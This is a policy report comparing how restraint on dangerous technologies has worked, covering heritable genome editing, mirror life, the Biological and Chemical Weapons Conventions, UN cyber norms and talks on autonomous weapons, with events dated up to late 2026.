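Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so that a resulting child could pass the change on. From 2012 a new editing tool, CRISPR, made such changes much cheaper and easier. In December 2015 the American science and medicine academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a summit on the subject in Washington. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, chaired the summit's organising committee.

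*On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015) cited recombinant DNA as a case in which scientists had confronted the problems early. It supported laboratory research, including on early embryos, but opposed using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. It said going further would be "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" for the use in question. In *Statement by the Co-Sponsoring Presidents of the Summit on Human Gene Editing* (Cicerone, Dzau and colleagues, 2015), the presidents of the four academies said they were ready to set up a continuing forum.

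The second summit opened in Hong Kong in November 2018. Days earlier, news had broken that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV, and that a woman had given birth to twins from them. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) cites the 2015 warning, which He Jiankui had ignored. The committee called his work irresponsible and listed its faults, including the lack of a good medical reason. But it also said it was time to define a responsible route towards clinical trials. Critics thought this an odd moment to suggest that the practice might eventually be acceptable.

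The Chinese government acted more forcefully. Its investigators reported that He had raised his own money, forged ethical review papers and evaded supervision. A third edited child was born in 2019, and that December a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Chinese rules had forbidden implanting edited embryos since 2003, but set no specific criminal penalty. A 2021 change to the criminal law made it a crime in serious cases, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

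The third summit, in London in 2023, concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". Three professional and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium in Telegraft Hub's *Call for a 10-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing* (2025). The Global Observatory for Genome Editing held another summit in 2025. According to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025*, the organisers wanted to hear more from people whose views came from religion, ethics or personal experience.

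The 2015 statement failed to stop He Jiankui because it depended on each scientist's willingness to follow it. He needed a standard laboratory tool, a fertility clinic and couples who wanted children. No international body could inspect his laboratory, and no foreign funder could stop his project by refusing a grant. A few American scientists knew about his plans, and some advised him against them, but none alerted the public, and the summits had not given them anyone to report to.

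The norm may still have restrained other people. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to edit embryos and start pregnancies if he got approval. Russia's health ministry called this premature, in line with the World Health Organization's advice, and he is not known to have gone ahead. Such evidence of a changed plan is rare for early talks. But the resistance came from a ministry, and the summits deserve only part of the credit for its position.

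Other factors could also explain the small number of cases. Cobb notes that heritable editing is illegal in most countries. It could easily harm a child, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead. Many scientists would have avoided heritable editing even without a summit.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms, but nobody has yet built one. Scientists do make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

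In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning. They feared that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, so it could spread unchecked if it escaped. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal and changed their minds after studying the risks. They estimated that the capability was "at least a decade away" and would need large investments.

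Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium, so some doubt remains about how dangerous one would be. British government science advisers have pointed out that the unfamiliar structure that could help it avoid an immune system could also make it worse at infecting cells. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a 2026 Russian-language report from kz24.news that describes this advice, reasonably objects to claims that such a bacterium would certainly destroy all life.

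The warning led quickly to more meetings. Participants at the Asilomar anniversary discussed mirror life in February 2025, and one of their entreaties rejected the idea that creating it is inevitable. More than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June, according to Particle.news' *Scientists Renew Push to Ban 'Mirror Life' Research After New Warning*. A working group at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institution, includes scientists from China, Britain and South Africa. In 2026 there was a debate in Geneva and, on 28 September, an international conference at the National University of Singapore.

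The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several funders in the United States have refused to fund research aimed at creating mirror life or told scientists that their other work should avoid enabling it. This may be an effective early control, because the work is still expensive. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, an account of the Geneva debate, names the US National Science Foundation, China's National Natural Science Foundation and the European Commission among the early supporters of mirror biology. If those three agreed to refuse the same projects, laboratories would have far fewer sources of money.

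The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has also issued a brief on mirror life. According to United Nations University's summary, the brief recommends responsible policy well before mirror life becomes feasible, and describes the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. In July 2026 RAND proposed a stricter strategy, which aims to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. According to kz24.news, RAND argues that ordinary regulation corrects mistakes after they happen, which might be too late once a viable organism exists.

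None of these statements, meetings or funding decisions binds a government. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that prevention is proving difficult even though nearly all experts agree about the danger. Part of the difficulty is deciding where research should stop. A ban on the finished organism would leave scientists free to work on almost every step towards it, while an earlier limit could block useful drug research. The Straits Times article proposes global rules against work aimed at mirror life and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, so that companies could spot suspicious projects without a ban on the useful molecules.

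Of the cases in this report, mirror life comes closest to talks on a technology before it exists. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria do not believe anyone is currently trying to make them, so nobody has to give up a lead, as the Americans would have had to in 1946.

### The conditions that made restraint possible

The three technologies differ in how many people could work on them, who paid, and what those people would lose by stopping.

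| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Heritable editing, 2015–2018 | Mirror life, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories capable of the work | Few enough for their leaders to meet in one room | Many | None yet |
| Funding | A few public agencies, above all the NIH | Public agencies, but one scientist could raise enough himself | Large investment needed, with public agencies prominent so far |
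| Commercial stakes | Mostly in the future, though universities had sought a patent | Modest | Real for mirror molecules, small for organisms |
| What scientists had to give up | Some experiments for seven months, then convenience | Pregnancies from edited embryos, with no fixed end | The organism itself, perhaps permanently |
| Means of enforcement | Conditions on research grants | National law, weak in China before 2021 | Refusal of funding by some agencies |

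The small number of laboratories made the 1974 pause easier to keep. Scientists knew each other, read each other's results and depended on each other for materials, so a violator would have found it hard to publish without criticism. He Jiankui worked in a much larger field and hid his work until the twins had been born.

Shared funding probably mattered more. The NIH made the Asilomar statement a condition of doing ordinary research across the United States, without waiting for Congress. It also funded some leading European laboratories. No funder had that kind of influence over He Jiankui. Agencies in the United States, China and Europe could still have it over mirror-life research, but only while the work remains too expensive for a determined individual, and costs can fall quickly.

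Rules also fail when anyone can copy the technology. Evo 2 is an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences. According to Rice University, its developers left known human viruses out of the training data as a precaution, but within a month of publication a user had added such data and posted the altered model online. A pause among a few expert laboratories would not have prevented this, because the user needed only the published model.

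Modest commercial stakes helped in 1975, when the pause delayed scientific papers more than sales. Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it becomes commercial, and he cites AI as a case where large financial interests have already made restriction very difficult. His conclusion is a little too strong for biology. Gene-splicing became a large industry, and its companies followed the NIH guidelines even when they took no NIH money. But most of those companies started after the guidelines were in place, so they could plan their laboratories around the rules instead of giving up a profitable product.

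## The ban on biological weapons and its missing inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, nearly three years before the Asilomar conference. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 187 member states, according to Wasil and colleagues, but no inspectors, and its members have argued since the early 1990s about whether to add them.

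### Why a treaty was possible in 1972

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of germs in war, but states could still make and store them, and several had joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind. In 1968 Britain proposed a new treaty on biological weapons alone. Both superpowers held large stocks of chemical weapons and expected to keep them, so a joint ban would have faced opposition from both militaries. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries opposed separating the two, because they feared that governments would ban biological weapons, which nobody relied on, and then lose interest in banning chemical ones.

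On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. One argument for the decision was that germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, and that the United States could deter an attack with its nuclear weapons. A more self-interested argument was that a cheap weapon of mass destruction helps poor countries more than rich ones, so the richest country should not show everyone how to build it.

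Nixon gave up biological weapons that probably worked but that the United States could do without. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that an aircraft could infect a very large area, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option open.

In March 1971 the Soviet government dropped its objection to a separate treaty on biological weapons, and that August the Soviet Union and the United States submitted identical drafts. The treaty's members promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and those talks took another two decades.

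An early British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the final text does not. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may hold a veto. The United States could accept this because it was already destroying its own weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The two governments had disagreed in 1946 over the sequence of disarmament, but this was not an obstacle now because American officials did not think Soviet cheating would matter much.

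### A ban on purposes

Article I of the convention is the standard example of a general-purpose criterion. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". There is no list of forbidden germs. A vaccine company may keep anthrax, but an army that grows the same strain to fill bombs breaks the treaty. A second clause bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use. (Wasil and colleagues include use among the things the convention prohibits. Article I does not mention it, because the 1925 protocol already did, and members only declared in 1996 that the convention covers use in effect.)

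New science tested this wording about six months after the treaty opened for signature, when Paul Berg's laboratory published the first recombinant DNA molecules. A list drawn up in 1972 would have needed amending, probably more than once. Instead, the members agreed at their first review conference, in 1980, that Article I was broad enough to cover recent discoveries, and in 1986 they confirmed that it applied to artificially created agents as well as natural ones. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by the analyst Richard Guthrie, points out that the criterion covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet. By the same reasoning, it would cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon.

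A ban that depends on purpose is hard to inspect. Anthrax in a laboratory refrigerator is not in itself a violation, so an inspector would have to judge why the laboratory has it and whether the amount fits that explanation. Article I also does not mention research, so a government can do a lot of worrying work and call it defence. The negotiators of 1972 could ignore these difficulties because the convention did not provide for inspectors.

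### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention on the first day and became one of its three depositary governments. In 1973 it began building Biopreparat, a weapons programme disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Wasil and colleagues write that Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled enormous quantities of anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Its scientists used the new genetic techniques to try to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The programme ran for 18 years, although Article I plainly forbade it.

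The first public clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson, the biologist whom Berg had left out of Asilomar, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. The convention gave no one the power to demand an inspection of the site.

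In 1986 members agreed to exchange yearly reports on their high-security laboratories and on unusual outbreaks, as a confidence-building measure. The Soviet Union sent reports while it continued to make biological weapons.

The programme came to light because two of its senior scientists left. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, reached the United States in 1992. British and American leaders confronted the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the sites. The experts could not enter some rooms, but they were convinced that they had seen a weapons programme. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Two years later Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind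 of the military site.

Wasil and colleagues rightly say that all this went undetected because the convention lacked verification, but the negotiators probably could not have had a treaty with inspections. The Soviet government had refused more than three inspections a year under the proposed test ban, and it would hardly have opened its germ laboratories a decade later. The realistic alternative was no treaty, and the Soviet programme might well have existed without one too. The treaty at least gave Western governments a legal complaint when they finally had evidence. The visits of 1991 also suggest that even limited access can reveal a lot if the inspectors know where to go, as these inspectors did from a defector.

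### The attempt to add inspections

In September 1991 the members set up a group of government experts to study whether anyone could verify the ban. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, from satellite pictures to sampling inside laboratories. It concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations would make violations harder to hide.

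This group of experts only assessed measures. A separate body, the Ad Hoc Group, began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. Wasil and colleagues conflate the two when they attribute the protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 to the experts. By the spring of that year, the Ad Hoc Group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of more than 200 pages. Countries would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. A small international staff would have visited randomly selected declared sites, and members could have requested an investigation at any site, declared or not.

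On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that further drafting would not make it acceptable. He gave three main reasons, and supporters of the protocol had answers to each.

**Detection.** Mahley said the protocol would let a country hide significant work "in legitimately undeclared facilities". A small laboratory that met none of the criteria for declaration could grow a dangerous amount of bacteria, and inspectors would never see it on their regular visits. Supporters replied that investigations were meant to deal with such cases, and that declarations and visits would at least make cheating harder. Some added that American negotiators had spent years weakening the provisions they now called too weak.

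Visits could expose commercial secrets. A drug company's most valuable property may be one strain of microbe, which a visitor could carry away on a swab. The American drug industry's trade association had lobbied hard against random visits. Supporters of the draft pointed out that it let a company cover equipment, refuse samples and negotiate which rooms visitors could enter. Several governments had held practice visits at biological plants and reported that these protections worked.

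A full declaration of biodefence work might show an enemy which diseases a country could not treat. Supporters of declarations answered that secret defensive work looks like offensive work to other countries. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from parts anyone could buy. The government called both projects defensive. Critics doubted that Article I allowed the bomb, and suspected that officials had opposed declarations partly to avoid discussing whether it did.

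The inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War gave both sides evidence about detection. UN inspectors there had far greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone, yet they took until 1995 to get Iraq to admit it had produced biological weapons. They got the admission largely by showing that Iraq had imported tonnes more growth medium, the food for bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. Mahley was right that the protocol could not have reliably caught a determined cheat. His objection is weaker as a reason for having no protocol, since the convention alone offered even less chance of catching one.

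The other countries might have continued the talks without the United States. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that several delegates wanted to, but the talks stopped because the group worked by consensus. A protocol without the country with the largest biotechnology industry would have been much less useful, but it might have gained members later. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate altogether, and the review conference adjourned for a year.

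### The chemical treaty

By 2001, an inspectorate for chemical weapons had been working for four years. Governments finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and it took effect in 1997. Like the ban on biological weapons, it has a general-purpose criterion, which covers any toxic chemical meant as a weapon. It also lists particular chemicals that companies must declare and inspectors must count. According to the British government, Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018. That family of poisons was not on any list at the time, but using it was still illegal under the general-purpose criterion. Members added Novichoks to the lists the following year.

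The chemical industry took part in the talks for years before they ended. Companies did not want the public to associate them with Iraq's gas attacks of the 1980s, which had relied on chemicals bought abroad, and they preferred one set of international rules to a patchwork of export bans. In 1989 diplomats and company representatives from dozens of countries met in Canberra to discuss the treaty. More than a dozen governments also rehearsed inspections at working plants. The rehearsals showed which records inspectors needed, how long a visit took and which secrets were at risk, so negotiators could write rules for handling confidential information before companies had to rely on them. When the US Senate debated the treaty, the main American chemical trade association lobbied for it.

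The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared plants and oversees the destruction of weapons. Under the convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another at about 12 hours' notice. The accused country cannot refuse. Stopping the inspection takes a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member council, whereas under a consensus rule a single country could block it. No member is known to have used this power, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

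The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well for declared weapons and unevenly for everything else. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, credits the convention with helping to eliminate entire declared stockpiles and calls Russia the gravest threat to it. Syria joined in 2013, kept using chemical weapons and lost its voting rights in 2021. The dispute began to resolve only after the Assad government fell. The UK government's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomes the return of Syria's rights and the destruction of 42 leftover munitions in August 2026. Inspectors had not changed Assad's mind, but they had the equipment and legal authority to start work once his successors let them in.

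Some of the contrast with biology comes from the weapons themselves.

| Feature | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed for war | Usually many tonnes | Can be grown from a small sample in days or weeks |
| Signs of production | Bulk purchases of particular ingredients | Fermenters and growth media that vaccine makers and breweries also use |
| Effect of destroying a stock | Expensive to reverse | Easy to reverse if anyone keeps a sample |
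| Natural background | Nerve agents do not occur in nature | Most agents also cause natural outbreaks |
| What a sample could give a competitor | Often little | Sometimes the product itself |

These differences explain why biological inspections would be weaker than chemical ones, but not really why there are none. The experts of 1993, the practice visits and the work in Iraq all suggested that partial checks would have had some value.

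The order of negotiation seems to explain much of the rest. The chemical negotiators offered the ban, the inspections and access to trade as one package, and a country that stayed out faced limits on buying certain chemicals. The biological negotiators were trying to add inspections to a ban already in force, so a government could reject the protocol and remain a member in good standing. Drug companies also had little to gain from a deal and a lot to protect. Timing mattered too. The chemical talks ended just after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow both wanted agreements, while the protocol reached its last stage under a new American administration that distrusted such agreements.

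The consensus rule cannot explain the difference, because the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the chemical treaty, had the same rule.

### The working group since 2022

Countries trade accusations about biological weapons but have no inspectors to settle them. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) takes as fact that Russia and North Korea have active offensive programmes. Russia denies having one and accuses the United States of running military laboratories in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine deny this. In 2022 Russia became the first treaty member to bring a formal complaint to the Security Council. Only China joined it in voting for an investigation, while three Council members voted against and ten abstained.

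That December, the members agreed to try again. They set up a working group on seven subjects, including verification, scientific advice and help for poorer countries, and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but when its seventh session closed in December 2025, they had agreed on only about half of the draft report. Guthrie, who attended, writes that Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation had supported it.

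Progress was faster in 2026. The chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, marked text green when delegations had formally agreed it and yellow when they had agreed it in informal talks. About 60 percent of the draft was green or yellow at the start of the February session and 75 percent at the end. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) puts the figure at 93.5 percent after the August session. This figure overstates the progress, because the remaining passages were the hardest and every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails.

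Meyer made headway in August mainly by moving talks out of the full meeting. He set aside the worst disputes and sent the others to small groups, often led by delegates from opposite sides, such as India and Norway on trade sanctions. The groups borrowed wording that members had accepted at earlier conferences. But some countries had sent only one person, who could not attend several private meetings at once. Chad had a similar problem in the space committee in the 1960s.

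Guthrie writes that the Iranian and Russian delegations had objected most in the recent sessions. Russia had also blocked the rules of procedure for the members' annual meetings in a dispute over the role of observers, which reduced those meetings to formalities. The United States opposed letting non-member bodies such as the European Union pay into a fund for poorer countries, and it wanted to remove language on fair regional and gender representation among the scientific advisers.

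Several disputes were still open after August. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporters insist on their right to refuse. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the American non-profit NTI, also lists these transfer controls among the most contested subjects. Delegations also disagreed about how far the new bodies should work by consensus, and any delegation could veto a decision on that question.

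On verification, the working group had agreed only to recommend that the 2027 review conference create another working group. Some delegations said that no verification system could work unless it was legally binding, while others also wanted to consider voluntary measures. The United States wanted the new group to look only at the ban and the duty to destroy stocks. Others wanted it to examine every article, including the promise to share biology for peaceful use. In August a Dutch diplomat settled most of the wording by borrowing from Article I.

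The American position was unclear. In September 2025 President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system", a promise the Carnegie Endowment called unexpected. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* notes that the promise seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition, but that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. Software might help experts compare declarations with trade records or scientific papers, but Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that software cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to. Eleven months after the speech, American diplomats in Geneva were still raising questions about the words "legally-binding".

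The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the group's tenth session, the last before its mandate runs out, for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". A few delegates were already wondering whether to take up the subject under the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead.

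## United Nations talks on cyber operations and autonomous weapons

The United Nations has hosted talks on cyber operations since 1998 and on autonomous weapons since 2014. Both sets of talks follow the UN space committee's practice of deciding by consensus, and neither has produced a binding rule. Both technologies depend on software, which gives inspectors much less to find than biological weapons do, where they can search for fermenters and freezers full of samples. A government can use ordinary computers to prepare a cyber attack, and a drone that chooses its own targets may be physically identical to one that waits for an operator.

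### Cyber talks since 1998

In September 1998 Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the UN Secretary-General about the danger of "information weapons". That December the General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution on the subject without a vote. The resolution did little more than ask governments for their views. Few armed forces had cyber units then, so the talks began before the technology was widespread.

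Russia ultimately wanted a treaty on cyber operations, but the United States did not. It had the most advanced capabilities to lose, and its officials doubted that anyone could verify a ban. They also distrusted the Russian term "information security" because it covers online content as well as networks, and so could justify censorship.

The Assembly passed the problem to small groups of government experts, who had to agree on every word of their reports. Later it added groups open to all member states.

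| Group | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2004–2005 | 15 | No report |
| Experts, 2009–2010 | 15 | Short report recommending more dialogue and confidence-building measures |
| Experts, 2012–2013 | 15 | Agreement that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to cyber operations |
| Experts, 2014–2015 | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms |
| Experts, 2016–2017 | 25 | No report |
| Experts, 2019–2021 | 25 | Detailed guidance on each norm |
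| Open group, 2019–2021 | All states | First report agreed by the whole UN membership, reaffirming the norms |
| Open group, 2021–2025 | All states | Directory of contact points and plan for a permanent body |

The 2013 agreement mattered because some governments had suggested that cyberspace needed entirely new law. If the Charter applies, a cyber attack that does as much damage as a bombing raid can be just as illegal. The experts did not say which attacks would be illegal.

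The 2015 norms are more specific. Under three of them, a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for wrongful cyber acts, should not deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, and should not attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. Under most of the others, states should cooperate and follow good security practices, such as answering requests for help and reporting software flaws responsibly.

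In 2017 the experts failed to agree on what the 2013 principle implied. Western members wanted the report to confirm that the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyber operations. Cuba's expert objected that this would make cyberspace a legitimate battlefield, and Russia and China reportedly had similar objections. Because of this dispute, the group did not adopt the rest of its draft either.

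The two camps then set up rival groups. In 2018 the General Assembly approved a Russian resolution for a group open to every state, by 119 votes to 46, and an American one for another round of expert talks, by 138 to 12. Many countries voted for both. Both groups finished in 2021 with reports that endorsed the same 11 norms, although the split could easily have produced two incompatible sets of rules. The experts also agreed to mention the laws of war, noting that these apply only in armed conflict and that saying so does not encourage conflict.

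The most practical result came in May 2024, when the UN opened a directory of contact points. More than 100 governments have each named a diplomat and a technical specialist whom others can reach during a serious incident. This modest incident channel lets a country that suspects another call the right person before it retaliates.

In July 2025 all UN members agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which began meeting in 2026. It has regular full sessions, two smaller groups for practical work and a review conference every five years. Russia hoped for a path to a treaty, while France and many others wanted a body to help countries carry out the existing norms. The compromise allows both, but a treaty is unlikely because decisions require consensus.

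### Have states kept the cyber norms?

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on its members to be guided by the new norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, causing damage that the White House put at $10 billion. On the morning of the Russian invasion in February 2022, another attack disabled satellite modems across Ukraine and cut remote access to thousands of German wind turbines. Western governments blamed Russia for all three attacks, and Russia denied responsibility.

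Other governments have been accused too. In 2022, Albania blamed Iran for a cyberattack on its public services and broke off diplomatic relations. Iran denied involvement. American agencies say Chinese hackers have hidden inside American power, water and transport networks to prepare for sabotage in a future war, which China denies. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had similarly placed code in Russia's power grid, but President Trump called the report untrue. Hiding in a network to prepare for later sabotage may not break the norm, because the norm forbids intentional damage and the intruder has not yet caused any.

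Attackers can route their operations through computers in other countries and imitate each other's code. Parts of the program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea resembled the work of North Korean hackers. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack, along with NotPetya and the 2015 power cut. Intelligence agencies often find the culprit, but they may take years and are reluctant to publish evidence that would reveal their methods. The experts of 2015 wrote that governments should substantiate their accusations, but no international body is responsible for checking them.

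It is hard to find a state that dropped a planned attack because of the UN norms on cyber operations. The best evidence of restraint comes from outside the UN. In September 2015, President Obama and President Xi promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye later found far fewer Chinese intrusions into foreign firms, but the decline had started about a year before the promise. The UN norms have given victims a standard to cite when they complain, but have not reliably protected the power grids they cover.

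Traditional arms control would be very difficult for cyber weapons, even with goodwill on all sides. A cyber weapon often depends on a software flaw that the manufacturer does not know about. A government that showed the weapon to an inspector would risk losing it, because the manufacturer could then learn of the flaw and fix it. The cyber talks have therefore dealt with how states use their software rather than what software they own.

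### Autonomous weapons since 2014

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which members add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiaries. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing from the government of the Netherlands, which chaired the recent talks, notes that the CCW's 128 parties include all the major military powers. Several of these powers have not joined some other weapons treaties.

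An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) defines such a weapon by what it does rather than how it looks. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A remotely piloted drone does not count if its operator chooses the target and decides when to attack, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. Since the 1980s, ships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and few navies would give them up.

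Diplomats held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, and a formal group of government experts began work in 2017. According to *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017), a report for a disarmament group, most states at the first session already thought a binding instrument was the best option. In 2019 the group of experts agreed on 11 guiding principles, none of which bans a weapon. Under the principles, international humanitarian law (the laws of war that protect civilians and limit suffering) applies to these weapons, people cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine, and rules should not hold back peaceful uses of the technology.

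The United States consistently preferred voluntary measures to a treaty. In December 2021 it proposed a code of conduct (AFP, *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots*, 2021), and in 2023 it said the time was not right to negotiate a treaty. According to Breaking Defense (2023), American officials feared that a treaty would deny useful and even life-saving technology to the countries that obeyed it.

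In November 2023 the parties gave the experts three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in a later meeting report, UN 2025). The last phrase let the experts write rules without deciding whether the rules would be binding. They worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised after each round of comments. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

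The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, although Le Poidevin had reported for Reuters that day that American and Russian opposition might prevent it. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, has the most detailed summary. Under the final report, states should limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an operation, keep a responsible human chain of command, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much.

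The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, thought this mostly restated existing law. It wanted outright bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support among the experts but was dropped from the final text.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. The table shows the votes in its First Committee, which handles disarmament.

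| Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against |

The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, according to a UN summary from the time. The second opened talks in New York to all states, including those outside the CCW, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The coalition's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* says that the third asked the CCW experts to finish their text with a view to future negotiations. Belarus, Israel and North Korea joined the United States and Russia in opposing the fourth, and China abstained.

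Opposition to a treaty is concentrated in a few powerful countries, but enthusiasm for one is less widespread than 163 votes would suggest. The four votes were on softer wording than a call for a treaty. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", and an instrument can be voluntary. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Of these, 66 were CCW parties, barely more than half of the convention's members.

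### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning in a dispute over the rights of observers. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU*, had reported the day before that Russia would challenge the long-standing practice of letting organisations such as the European Union speak. The delegates never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they could not formally review how the convention was working, but they could still negotiate over the experts' next task.

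| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted text | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | 2028 | 10 a year |

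The United States argued that governments could apply a voluntary document without waiting for ratification and revise it as the technology changed. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven countries replied that the remaining disputes should be negotiated rather than discussed further. A voluntary text can take effect quickly, but the American timetable would not have produced a first version for three years.

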